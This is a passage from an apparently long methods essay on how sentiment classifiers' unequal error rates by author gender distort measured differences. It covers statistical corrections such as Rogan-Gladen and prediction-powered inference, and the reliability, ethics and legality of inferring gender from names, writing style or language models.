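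With a classifier that has no neutral label, such as LEIA or SiEBERT, errors in the two directions can cancel out. Suppose half of each gender's posts are negative and half positive, and the classifier reverses 10% of women's posts and 15% of men's. It labels 45 + 5 = 50% of women's posts negative and 42.5 + 7.5 = 50% of men's. The factor would predict a false relative difference of 5.9%, but there is none, because the classifier reverses as many positive posts as negative ones within each group. If 70% of each gender's posts are negative, it labels 66% of women's posts and 64% of men's as negative, a false relative difference of 3.1%.

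Errors also shrink real differences. If 30% of women's posts and 20% of men's are sad, a classifier that detects 70% of sad posts in both groups and has a false positive rate of 10% flags 28% and 22%, a difference of 6 points instead of 10. If it detects only 65% of men's sad posts, it flags 28% and 21%, and the 7-point difference is still smaller than the true one. A small difference in the other direction could disappear or reverse. With the same unequal detection rates, if 20% of women's posts and 21% of men's are sad, the classifier flags 22% and 21.6%.

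### Published comparisons at risk

If women and men express an emotion equally often and the false positive rates are equal, the detected rates differ by *f* × *D*. Dividing a published difference by a plausible value for *f* therefore gives the error gap, *D*, that could have produced that difference alone.

*Probing Public Perceptions of Antidepressants on Social Media* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a RoBERTa model trained on tweets to classify posts about antidepressants, most of them from Reddit. The model labelled as negative 38.8% of women's posts (10,181 of 26,245) and 37.6% of men's (3,764 of 10,008). If 40% of the posts were truly negative, an error gap of 3 points, which would be small compared with the gaps on TalkLife, would produce this 1.2-point difference.

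The direction of this comparison is uncertain in any case. The model gave men's posts a significantly higher average score for negative sentiment but labelled a slightly larger share of women's posts negative. The labels depended on a cut-off of 0.7, while the averages used every score. If the classifier also misses more of men's negative posts, correcting for this would strengthen the finding that men's posts have a higher average score and weaken or reverse the finding that a larger share of women's posts are negative.

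*Large-Scale Social Media Analysis Reveals Emotions Associated with Nonmedical Prescription Drug Use* (Al-Garadi, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the NRC word list to tweets by people who had mentioned misusing prescription drugs. Women's median scores were 27% higher than men's for joy (0.317 against 0.249) and 13% higher for sadness (0.229 against 0.202). These scores measure emotional vocabulary, so women could score higher on both by expressing emotions in plainer words, even if they felt no differently from men.

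Men's median score for anger was slightly higher than women's (0.240 against 0.229). If the NRC list misses more of men's anger, the true difference is larger, so the error gap can't explain the difference. For sadness, the average TalkLife factor may be a poor guide to the NRC list's errors, because the list was the possible exception that seemed to miss more of women's negative posts.

*Male and Female Users' Differences in Online Technology Community*, by Sun, Mao and Yin (2020), reports a much larger difference. They classified 225,875 posts from a Chinese forum about the programming language Python. Among posts seeking information, 59% of women's and 38% of men's were positive. The difference was smaller in posts about making friends and advertising (66% against 55%) and almost absent in technical discussions (46% against 43%).

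If half of the information-seeking posts were truly positive, the classifier would need an error gap of about 41 points to produce the 21-point difference. Sun and colleagues' own test makes this explanation implausible. Measured against the labels they used for training, the classifier detected a slightly smaller share of women's positive posts (76.7%) than of men's (79.8%).

Only a very large difference in false alarms could then explain the result. If 40% of each gender's posts were truly positive, the classifier would have to label as positive 47% of women's remaining posts but only 10% of men's. Anyone who read a few dozen posts should notice such a difference. Mismatched topics are a more likely problem. The most typical words for "seeking information help" differed between women and men, so the category may cover different kinds of post for each gender.

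These calculations show how easily an error gap could explain each result. They are not corrected estimates, because nobody has measured the gap for these posts against the authors' own labels.

### Multiplying men's count overcorrects

Thelwall suggests measuring the classifier's accuracy separately for women and men, then multiplying men's results by a factor that makes up for the extra missed posts. In the example with 22% and 21%, the factor is 0.70 / 0.65, or 1.077, which raises men's rate to 22.6%. Men now appear sadder than women because the multiplier also enlarges the 8 points of false alarms in men's rate, which were the same for both genders. Both rates are still at least 2 points above the true 20%.

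Rogan and Gladen published a better formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two parts of a detected rate. With a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *q*,

detected rate = *tf* + *q*(1 − *f*) = *q* + *f*(*t* − *q*)

Solving for the true rate gives

*f* = (detected rate − *q*) / (*t* − *q*)

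For women this is (22 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 20%, and for men it is (21 − 10) / (65 − 10) = 20%. The formula subtracts the false alarms, then scales up what remains.

### What labelled data the formula needs

To estimate *t* and *q* for each gender, the researcher needs correctly labelled posts by women and by men, including some that express the emotion and some that don't. TalkLife's mood tags can supply the true positive rates, but not the rate of false alarms on neutral posts.

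If the emotion is rare, a random sample provides little information about missed posts. When 5% of posts are sad and the classifier detects 70% of them, 400 random posts will include about 20 sad ones, of which it misses about six. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) instead recommends sampling separately within each group and each classifier label. The researcher must then weight the sampled posts to match the whole collection. The paper also recommends hiding the outcome under study from the people who check the labels, because it can influence their judgement. In a study of gender, they should not know who wrote the post.

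The corrected rate also depends on whose labels count as correct. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, a model labelled 23.3% of posts as educational. The Rogan-Gladen formula reduced this to 19.5% when the researchers used their final reference labels, but the result was 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with another's. For the same reason, a correction based on readers' labels does not remove any gender bias in those labels.

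### Removing a small bias can add a larger uncertainty

The formula divides by *t* − *q*, called Youden's *J*, so it magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/*J*². A classifier with a *J* of 0.3 therefore gives a margin of error about twice as wide as one with a *J* of 0.6.

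Suppose a researcher in the example labels 500 random posts from each gender, about 100 of them sad, and estimates all four rates from these. The corrected difference between women and men would have a 95% margin of error of about 7.4 points, even if the classifier has processed millions of other posts, while the uncorrected difference was wrong by only 1 point. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 27,000 labelled posts per gender.

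In practice, researchers often have much less labelled data. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the formula to correct two conditions in an experiment on language models, with 48 labelled items for each. The interval for the difference included zero, and the paper concludes that this sample was too small for a precise result. Fiedler cites earlier work showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw count.

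The confidence interval for the corrected estimate has to include the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a bootstrap that does this. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer resamples the scientific papers in the study, draws new values for the two error rates with a spread that reflects the size of the labelled sample, and applies the correction formula again. For social media posts, the researcher would resample authors instead of papers, for the same reason as when testing for a gap.

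### Error rates from another group or platform

To label less data, a researcher might estimate one pair of rates for everyone. In the example, the pooled rates would be 67.5% and 10%, and the corrected rates would be 20.9% for women and 19.1% for men. The false difference grows from 1 point to 1.7 because the formula scales it up as if errors had shrunk a real difference.

Fiedler showed that assuming equal error rates can reverse a comparison between two groups. In the example, language models graded biology answers from two other models, which play the role of women and men here. The graders judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, so using the same error rates for both led to the confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each group and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that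 includes zero is not enough to justify pooling the groups, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

Error rates measured on another platform carry a similar risk. The formula allows for sad posts being more common on TalkLife than elsewhere, but it assumes that the classifier detects the same share of sad posts on both platforms and wrongly flags the same share of other posts. Both shares may change with post length, topic and how openly people write.

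Suppose a researcher borrows detection rates of 70% for women and 65% for men, but the classifier actually detects 70% of sad posts by either gender on the platform being studied. If 20% of each group's posts are sad and the false positive rate is 10%, the classifier flags 22% of posts in both groups. The formula then gives estimates of 20% for women and 21.8% for men, a false relative difference of 9%. If the borrowed rates had been right, the formula would have removed a false difference of only 4.8%.

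Even a labelled sample from the right platform can mislead if the researcher chose the posts for convenience. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* points out that the correction will be wrong if the posts that count most in the final estimate are harder to classify than those in the sample.

### A test on human values in news and manifestos

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested these corrections on real texts. The study used a classifier to detect appeals to 19 human values, such as achievement and security, in news articles and party manifestos, and compared its results with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. It grouped the texts by genre and language rather than by author gender, but the statistical problem is the same.

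When Yeste and Rosso set the cut-offs to match how often annotators had assigned each value, counting the classifier's labels gave nearly correct totals. The differences between manifestos and news were also about right, but the differences between languages came out about 40% too small.

Corrections that used error rates pooled across the two genres made the differences between manifestos and news 2.6 to 3.9 times too large. For concern about equality and justice, the experts found a difference of 10.2 points, but one correction put it at 30.4. The pooled rates were wrong for both genres. In sentences that did not appeal to this value, the classifier wrongly detected it 8.1% of the time in manifestos and 2.8% in news. It also found more of the true cases in manifestos (55%) than in news (41%).

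Estimating the error rates separately for each group removed the exaggeration on average, but the results were too noisy to be useful. Nine differences between genres were significant in the expert labels, but none were after this correction. The corrected differences between languages were off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for the uncorrected counts.

The most accurate methods applied each group's labelled documents directly to that group's estimate. One of these, prediction-powered inference, reduced the average error for languages to 0.94 points. It detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for counting.

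These results used about 58 labelled documents per language. Where the differences were clear, the method still did better than counting with about 22 documents, but it did worse with about six. The documents were long, so 22 contained more than 600 labelled sentences. Someone studying short posts would probably need hundreds of posts per gender.

### Combining a small labelled sample with the classifier

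Prediction-powered inference starts from the classifier's count and adds its average mistake in a labelled random sample. Let *P* be the share of all posts that the classifier flags, *p* the share it flags in the sample and *y* the true share in the sample. The estimate is

*y* + *λ*(*P* − *p*)

In the basic method, *λ* is 1. Suppose the classifier flags 22% of all women's posts. In a random sample of 500 women's posts, it flags 115 (23%). Of the 500, 105 (21%) are truly sad. The estimate is 21 + (22 − 23) = 20%. The researcher does not need to calculate a true or false positive rate, because the comparison between *y* and *p* already includes both kinds of error.

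A refinement called PPI++ chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor classifier gets a *λ* close to 0, which leaves little more than the labelled sample. In the running example, where both genders are sad 20% of the time, the methods compare as follows with 500 labelled posts per gender and a very large number of unlabelled ones:

| Method | Bias in the difference between women and men | 95% margin of error |
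|---|---|---|
| Count the classifier's labels | 1 point | close to 0 |
| Use only the labelled posts | none | ±5.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | none | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | none | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | none | ±4.1 points |

The Rogan-Gladen formula does worse here than ignoring the classifier. However, it can use labelled posts from outside the collection under study, which helps when a researcher can't label posts from that collection but trusts error rates from elsewhere. PPI++ is the most precise of the corrections, but its margin of error is still four times the bias it removes. With a gap this small, a researcher may do better to report the raw difference along with the range of error gaps that could explain it. Correction is more worthwhile when the classifier's bias is large or there are thousands of labelled posts.

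Design-based supervised learning also uses a labelled sample, but lets the researcher oversample some posts, such as those by men. A model first predicts each post's true label from the classifier's output and other information. The method then adjusts the prediction for each labelled post by adding the prediction error divided by the probability of selecting that post.

Suppose the model gives a post a 0.3 chance of being sad, the post is sad, and it had a 10% chance of being selected for labelling. Its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.3. The value is this large because the post also represents about nine similar posts that nobody labelled. It makes no sense as a description of one post, but the average over all posts comes out right.

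*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, including one of product reviews. Both did better on average than using the expert labels alone, but they became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference but less consistent. On a misinformation dataset, it did worse than the expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

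Both approaches assume that the labels in the sample are correct. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail when a text lacks the information needed to label it.

For research on what people feel, the labels should therefore come from the authors. A researcher could select posts at random and ask their authors how they felt when writing them. Some will not answer, and if lonely men are less likely to reply than lonely women, the correction will still undercount men's loneliness.

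## How well can an author's gender be known from profiles, names or writing?

To measure an error gap, researchers need to know whether a woman or a man wrote each text. TalkLife asked its users, but many collections of posts and reviews don't include self-reported gender, so researchers infer it from names or writing. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* compares the options for studies of academics and concludes that self-identification is the most valid source for a category that depends on how people see themselves, but that surveying everyone in a very large dataset is not feasible.

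### What people enter in a profile

Profile fields record the gender that authors report, but the platform determines how they can answer. TalkLife let people describe their gender in their own words. The Blog Authorship Corpus, a widely used collection of blogs from 2004, records only "male" or "female", so a non-binary blogger is either given one of those labels or left out.

People who leave the gender field blank drop out of the analysis. This does little harm if they leave it blank at random, but a woman who hides her gender to avoid harassment may also write more guardedly than other women.

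Some profile entries are false. PAN13, a collection of online conversations with self-reported gender and age, includes authors who pretended to be minors. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, could remove these authors because the file names identified them. Ordinary profile data has no such markers, so researchers can't tell which entries are false.

Even when users report their gender honestly, some groups may be too small to analyse, as with TalkLife's non-binary users. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only women and men hides differences within and across gender categories. A small group can still be included in the results. With 200 sad posts by 200 non-binary authors and an error rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a gap of 3 points but narrow enough to detect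 one of 15.

### A first-name rule, step by step

Thelwall inferred a TripAdvisor reviewer's gender from a first name only if the name had at least four letters and at least 90% of people with that name in the 1990 US census were the same gender. The rule also applied to the first part of a username, such as "Jazzy" in "JazzyG4532".

The length requirement excludes Amy and Tom, although neither name is ambiguous. The 90% requirement excludes names common among both women and men. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses Leslie as an example. If 77% of the Leslies in the reference data are women, a program that labels every Leslie a woman will be wrong about the other 23%.

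A name that only just meets the 90% requirement gives the wrong gender for one person in ten, but most names are much less ambiguous. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) looked up the first names of 14,464 Twitter users in US Social Security records. The median user had a name that belonged to one gender 99.6% of the time. The average error under Thelwall's rule should therefore be well below 10%, and manual checks confirmed that the rule was over 90% accurate.

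This accuracy depends on the reviewers resembling the people in the census. Suppose a name is 90% female in a population with equal numbers of women and men. On a programming forum where 20% of members are women, the ratio of women to men with that name becomes 0.9 × 20 to 0.1 × 80, or 18 to 8, so only 69% of the members with that name are women. Lockhart and colleagues report that the share of women varies this way within the American Sociological Association, where women make up 56% of all members, but 83% of the section on sex and gender and 33% of the section on mathematical sociology.

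The rule's main weakness is coverage, the share of people it labels. It labeled about 30% of reviewers. If 90% of those labels were right, it gave the correct gender for only about 27% of all reviewers. The unlabeled 70% or so were not a random sample, because the rule rejects pseudonyms, short names and names that are rare in the United States.

### How well name tools work, and for whom

Commercial tools draw on name records from many countries. To test three of them, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, used the results of international marathons, which publish runners' names alongside the gender they reported. The sample contained 6,000 women and 5,999 men of 137 nationalities. These are the results when the tools received no information about nationality:

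| Tool | Correct overall | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | Wrong or unlabelled, Europe | Wrong or unlabelled, Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 95.2% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Genderize.io | 92.0% | 9.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% |
| Gender API | 91.3% | 12.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |

For Chinese runners, the tools failed 23–28% of the time. One reason is that different Chinese names can have the same Latin spelling, even when parents give one mainly to girls and another mainly to boys. A better program can't recover the difference from that spelling.

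Many of these tools give a confidence score with each label, so a researcher can keep only the labels with the highest scores. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor labels with at least 90% confidence, the error rate among labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about 21% of runners no longer had a label. NamSor's errors were concentrated among Asian names, so a stricter threshold probably excludes people with those names most often.

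Language models are even more selective. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested them on 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. A label counted as correct if it matched the gender of most people with that name.

| Tool | Names labelled | Correct among labelled names | Correct among all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
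| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 7.0% |
| gender, a program using US records | 3.8% | 56.5% | 2.1% |

Haiku and Genderize.io were equally accurate on the 735 names that both labelled, at 85.4% each. Haiku looks much more accurate when the two are scored on different names, because it mostly labelled the easy ones and returned "Unknown" for the rest. Gemini kept some advantage over Genderize.io on the names that both labelled, with 87.7% correct against 80.9%. Returning "Unknown" so often also meant that Haiku identified only 10.4% of the mostly female names as female, compared with 61.6% for Genderize.io.

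Some Asian names are easier to classify. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), GPT-4o mini correctly inferred gender from Japanese names 93.7% of the time on average across four datasets, though the test used only 100 names from each.

A low overall error rate can hide very high rates for some groups. Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 people who had written social science articles and compared the gender they reported with the label from Genderize.io. The tool mislabeled 4.6% of them. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which works out to roughly 7% and 2%. The error rate was 43% for Chinese women and 13% for Chinese men.

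The tool can only output "female" or "male", so it was wrong about all 139 non-binary respondents. It was also wrong about 57% of the 97 transgender respondents, but 92% of those it misclassified were also non-binary. About 51 of the 97 were therefore non-binary, which leaves about 46 transgender women and men. The tool misclassified four or five of them, or roughly 10%. This rate is very uncertain because the group is so small, but it suggests that most of the errors come from having only two categories.

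Researchers who know the language can also classify names by hand, using clues that a foreign name list lacks. In *Gendered moral economies of sympathy after suicide in Arabic-language Facebook comments*, Tahat, AL-Tkhayneh and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,132 comments. They counted usernames beginning with "Umm" (mother of) as feminine and those beginning with "Abu" (father of) as masculine, and left 6.1% of comments undetermined. The coders agreed with one another about 90% of the time on the study's main variables, but agreement doesn't show that they identified the commenters' gender correctly.

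*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody can estimate the error of a name-based method in a new setting without self-reported data, and that results without such a check should not be taken seriously. The differences between Europe and Asia, and between sections of one professional association, support this. A tool's published accuracy describes the people it was tested on, so a researcher studying reviews or posts should ask at least a sample of the writers their gender.

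### Guessing gender from writing style

Author profiling means predicting traits such as gender or age from how someone writes. A researcher collects texts by people of known gender, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to other authors. Bamman and colleagues gave their classifier the counts of the 10,000 most frequent words in their Twitter data. The classifier learned a weight for each word, positive if the word suggested one gender and negative if it suggested the other, and added up the weights for each author.

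Emotion words such as "sad" and "love", emoticons, "omg" and drawn-out spellings like "nooo" were more typical of women. Swear words and the names of athletes, teams and technology products were more typical of men. The classifier correctly identified the gender of 88% of users, while always answering "man" would have been correct for 56%.

But the "known" gender in this test came from users' first names. The 88% therefore measures how often the classifier's prediction matched the gender suggested by the name, not the gender users would have reported.

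Chen and colleagues used self-reported gender instead. They combined each author's posts into one text and trained classifiers on two English collections, the PAN13 conversations and the blogs. Both had equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right half the time. The most accurate classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, gave these results:

| Training texts | Accuracy on conversations | Accuracy on blogs |
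|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the test | 64% | 79% |
| The other collection | 55% | 69% |

A classifier trained on blogs did hardly better than chance when tested on conversations. The simplest explanation is that it had partly learned what women and men blog about, which helps little on another site. Chen and colleagues found that errors were common when authors wrote about topics discussed mainly by the other gender. For example, a man who writes about shopping may be labelled a woman.

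The kind of text matters as well as its topic. Bamman and colleagues describe an earlier study of blogs in which women seemed to write in a more personal style and men in a more informational one. Women more often kept diaries, while men more often posted links with comments. These differences in style disappeared when the researchers compared blogs of the same kind. A classifier trained on all the blogs could have predicted gender fairly well by recognising diaries, but failed on a platform where everyone keeps a diary.

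These problems help explain why published accuracies range from 52% to 91% in a survey that Chen and colleagues cite. They also make writing style a poor way to infer gender in sentiment research. Emotion words are among the strongest signs of a female author, so a gender classifier will tend to mistake expressive men for women and reserved women for men. These mistakes can change the measured difference in sentiment errors between women and men.

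### Language models as guessers

A large language model can guess an author's gender without special training. In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), GPT-4o guessed whether reviews were written by women or men. When the prompt didn't mention emotion, GPT-4o answered "woman" for nearly every review. When the prompt mentioned emotion, it answered "woman" for 86% of the women's reviews and 62% of the men's, so it was right about only 38% of the men and about 62% of reviews overall. Accuracy reached 70% where the model cited emotional expression or style as its reason, so its better guesses relied on the same trait that a sentiment study would measure.

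Newer models vary greatly in accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six of them to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to the writers' ages and genders. The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Accuracy ranged from 94% for Claude Fable 5 to 23% for DeepSeek V4, compared with 33% for random matching. Three models attributed the boy's formal, cautious answer to the woman in more than half of their attempts.

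Three texts are far too few to estimate how accurate these models are in general. Because each label combined an age with a gender, we also can't tell whether the models misjudged the boy's gender or only his age. Three of the six models were, on average, more confident when they were wrong. Keeping only the most confident guesses improves a name tool's results, but it could make these models' results worse.

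Writing assistants now weaken the signs that all these methods depend on. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict gender from people's original texts, then tested them on versions of the same texts polished by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro. The average F1 score fell from 0.69 on the originals to 0.62 on the polished versions; random guessing would give about 0.50.

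After language models rewrote the texts, the classifiers also predicted "male" more often (*d* = 0.37, a small effect). The gender test used only 710 texts and language models that are now old, so current assistants may shift the predictions by a different amount. Still, a researcher who infers gender from recent posts could count some women as men because those women used an AI assistant. The TalkLife posts date from before such tools were in common use.

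### A resemblance is not an identity

Suppose a method labels an author "woman" because her name is Maria and she writes "omg". Her parents probably chose the name, and she writes like many women in the training data. Neither is her own statement of her gender. Lockhart and colleagues describe the output of name tools as an estimate of a cultural consensus about names. Tahat and colleagues call their measure "inferred public gender presentation", a more accurate term than "gender".

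Bamman and colleagues found that people whose writing doesn't fit their gender's average are not random exceptions, so the difference matters. They compared users' language with the gender of their connections, counting two users as connected if each had addressed the other publicly, at least two weeks apart.

| Users, by gender inferred from first name | Average share of connections who were women | Average share of connections who were men |
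|---|---|---|
| All women | 58% | 42% |
| Tenth of women whose language was most typical of women | 77% | 23% |
| Tenth of women whose language was least typical of women | 40% | 60% |
| All men | 33% | 67% |
| Tenth of men whose language was most typical of men | 22% | 78% |
| Tenth of men whose language was least typical of men | 51% | 49% |

Wrong labels could produce a weaker version of this pattern, since a man with a woman's name might both write like other men and talk mostly to men. But they can't explain all of it. Even if 2% of the people labeled as women were men, and all of them fell into the least typical tenth, they would make up a fifth of that group. The group's average share of female connections would then be about 53%, compared with the observed 40%.

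Bamman and colleagues think that people adapt their language to their audience and to their role in a conversation, and that "language does not reveal gender as a binary category". They also grouped users by vocabulary alone, and several groups did not fit the average differences between women and men. A single "female style" would misdescribe even the group with the highest share of women (90%), for example. Women in general used fewer standard dictionary words than men, but this group used more than men did. Its members often wrote about husbands and may have been older.

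People also perceive gender in language models, which have none. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), by Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 1,060 American adults who knew they were chatting with language models rated how masculine or feminine each one seemed. Models instructed to be "neither masculine nor feminine" were rated slightly masculine, averaging 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). One participant rated a model instructed to be very feminine as slightly masculine, citing its knowledge of mixed martial arts and saying it sounded "like my husband or brother".

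### Objections to guessing, and the case for having the data

Lockhart and colleagues object that assigning a gender to people overrides their own account of themselves, especially if they use initials or a neutral name to avoid being classified. They cite research linking misgendering to poorer health, and evidence that people consider misgendering by an algorithm more harmful than misgendering by a person. Tools with only two gender categories can also reinforce the belief that everyone is visibly either a woman or a man.

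Guessing an author's gender also raises a privacy concern, because it can reveal something the person chose not to disclose. Language models sometimes guess without being asked. *DAIQ* (2025) tested 18 models on questions that contained no demographic information and found that they often inferred the user's traits anyway and adjusted their answers to match. Prompts that encouraged the models to abstain made this much less common.

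The main reply is that an audit needs some gender data. If TalkLife had never asked its users their gender, nobody could have shown that classifiers miss more of men's emotions. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* makes a related argument that asking people is preferable on both ethical and scientific grounds, but that automated inference is unavoidable in large studies of past publications.

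An audit requires the gender of only a sample of users. About 1,100 authors of each gender, with one post each, can be enough to detect a 5-point gap, and a platform could ask that many volunteers their gender. The case for guessing is therefore weak when a company could ask, though it is stronger when the authors are dead or impossible to contact.

Inference is also appropriate when the research concerns perception. Someone studying whether readers reply more kindly to commenters with female names needs to know which gender readers associate with each name, whatever the commenters' identities. Lockhart and colleagues include this among their five principles. The other four are not inferring gender where it isn't justified, adapting the method to the population, using the method only for groups where it is accurate, and reporting totals instead of individual labels.

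Estimating the gender totals for a group can be more accurate than labelling each person, as well as less intrusive. If 100 people in a dataset are called Leslie, giving each one the most likely label produces 100 women, while adding up the probabilities gives 77 women and 23 men. But adding up the probabilities still counts no non-binary people, and restricting a study to groups with accurate labels could exclude most Chinese authors. Researchers who follow either principle therefore still need to ask people directly.

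### Data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A guessed gender attached to a username can therefore be personal data, even if the guess is wrong. Article 9 gives extra protection to categories such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not on that list, but the ordinary rules still apply. Whoever holds the data needs a legal basis for using them, may collect only what the purpose requires, and must take reasonable steps to keep them accurate. Article 89 allows some exceptions for research with safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

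The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to gender in two 2025 judgments. In January it held that a French rail company could not require customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" merely to personalise its messages, because it didn't need that information to sell a ticket. In March it held that Hungary had to correct the gender recorded for a transgender man in its asylum register, and could not demand proof of surgery. Both judgments bear on the use of software to guess gender, though neither case concerned it. A platform needs a reason to ask for gender, and people can have a wrong entry corrected. People whose gender a program has guessed can use that right only if they find out.

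## What happens to the measured gap when gender is guessed?

If wrong guesses about gender are unrelated to the classifier's errors, they make the measured error gap smaller than the true one. If the same features of a post influence both kinds of error, the measured gap can be much too large or even reversed. Smirnov and colleagues avoided the problem by using recorded gender, but several other studies of error gaps, including Thelwall's, relied on inferred gender.

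### Mistakes unrelated to the classifier's errors

Suppose a name tool sorts the authors of sad posts into "women" and "men". Women really wrote a share *a* of the posts labelled "women", and men wrote a share *b* of those labelled "men". Assume that the sentiment classifier does equally well on women whom the tool labels correctly and women whom it mislabels, and that the same is true of men. Each labelled group's error rate is then a mixture of the true rates:

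- error rate for "men" = *b* × men's rate + (1 − *b*) × women's rate
- error rate for "women" = *a* × women's rate + (1 − *a*) × men's rate

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are both 90%, a 5-point gap shrinks to 4 points. If both are 75%, it shrinks to 2.5 points, and if both are 50%, it disappears. A smaller gap is also harder to detect, so if guessing halves the gap, a study needs about four times as many posts.

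The measured gap also depends on the share of posts written by women. If a tool correctly labels 90% of women and 90% of men, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4 points when women and men write equally many posts. It is measured as 3.3 points when women write only 20% of the posts, because *a* is then 69% and *b* is 97%.

Guesses of this kind can hide a gap, but they don't produce one when the true gap is zero. A researcher who knows both shares can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by *a* + *b* − 1. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes an earlier result of the same form, in which the error in a measured disparity is proportional to both the guessing error and the true disparity.

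### Guessing gender from the style that causes the errors

Now suppose that 70% of women and 30% of men write explicitly about their feelings, and that the classifier misses 10% of explicit posts. The rest write indirectly, and it misses 30% of their posts. With 100 sad posts from each gender, the true error rates are

- women: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16%
- men: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24%

A tool that guesses gender from writing style might label every explicit writer a woman and every indirect writer a man. The researcher would then find error rates of 10% for "women" and 30% for "men", so a gap of 8 points becomes 20.

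Both *a* and *b* are 70% here, so the formula for unrelated mistakes would predict a measured gap of 3.2 points. A researcher who used that formula to correct the measured gap would divide 20 by 0.4 and report a gap of 50 points. The measured gap would also be 20 points if 55% of women and 45% of men wrote explicitly, when the true gap would be only 2, because the tool measures the difference between explicit and indirect writing.

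Guessing gender from writing style can also reverse the measured gap. In a hypothetical set of 100 angry posts by women and 100 by men, 10 of the women's posts and 30 of the men's contain swear words, which make the anger easy to detect. The classifier misses the anger in 5% of the posts with swear words, 25% of the women's other posts and 35% of the men's other posts. The true error rates are therefore 23% for women and 26% for men. If a crude tool labels everyone who swears a man and everyone else a woman, the measured error rates become 5% for "men" and 29% for "women".

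Names are less closely tied to style, but guessing gender from them can cause a similar problem. Suppose a tool is run on 100 women and 100 men and mislabels five of the women as men, all of whom write in a second language. The classifier's error rate is 40% on those five women's posts, 20% on the other women's and 25% on the men's. The true gap is 4 points, but counting the five women as men raises the measured gap to 5.7 points.

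### Evidence from insurance prices

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found that guessing race both shrank and exaggerated measured gaps in a single dataset. They took North Carolina voter records for 1.85 million people who had reported their race, and matched each person to the average car insurance premium for their postal area, age and gender. They then guessed each person's race from first name, surname and area.

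| Extra premium compared with white voters, dollars a month | Reported race | Expected if wrong guesses only mix the groups | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian voters | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Wrong guesses mix the groups, which by itself would have shrunk every measured difference. But both the guesses and the premiums depended partly on where people lived. A white person in a mostly Black area was more likely to be mislabelled as Black, and was also matched to that area's premium. For Black voters, this outweighed the shrinkage and made the measured difference larger than the true one.

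After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the difference between Black and white voters was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). Xin and colleagues say that the same mechanism applies to other guessed characteristics. When a tool guesses gender from writing, style takes the place of the postal area.

### One label per author, or a share of each post?

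Many tools return a probability, such as a 70% chance that the author is a man. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analyses two ways of using such probabilities. It studies race and loan approvals, but its results also apply to gender and classifier errors.

The thresholded estimator gives each author the label whose probability exceeds a cut-off of at least 50%, and drops authors for whom neither label does. The weighted estimator keeps everyone and counts each post partly as a man's and partly as a woman's. If *p* is the probability that a man wrote a post, and *E* is 1 when the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, then

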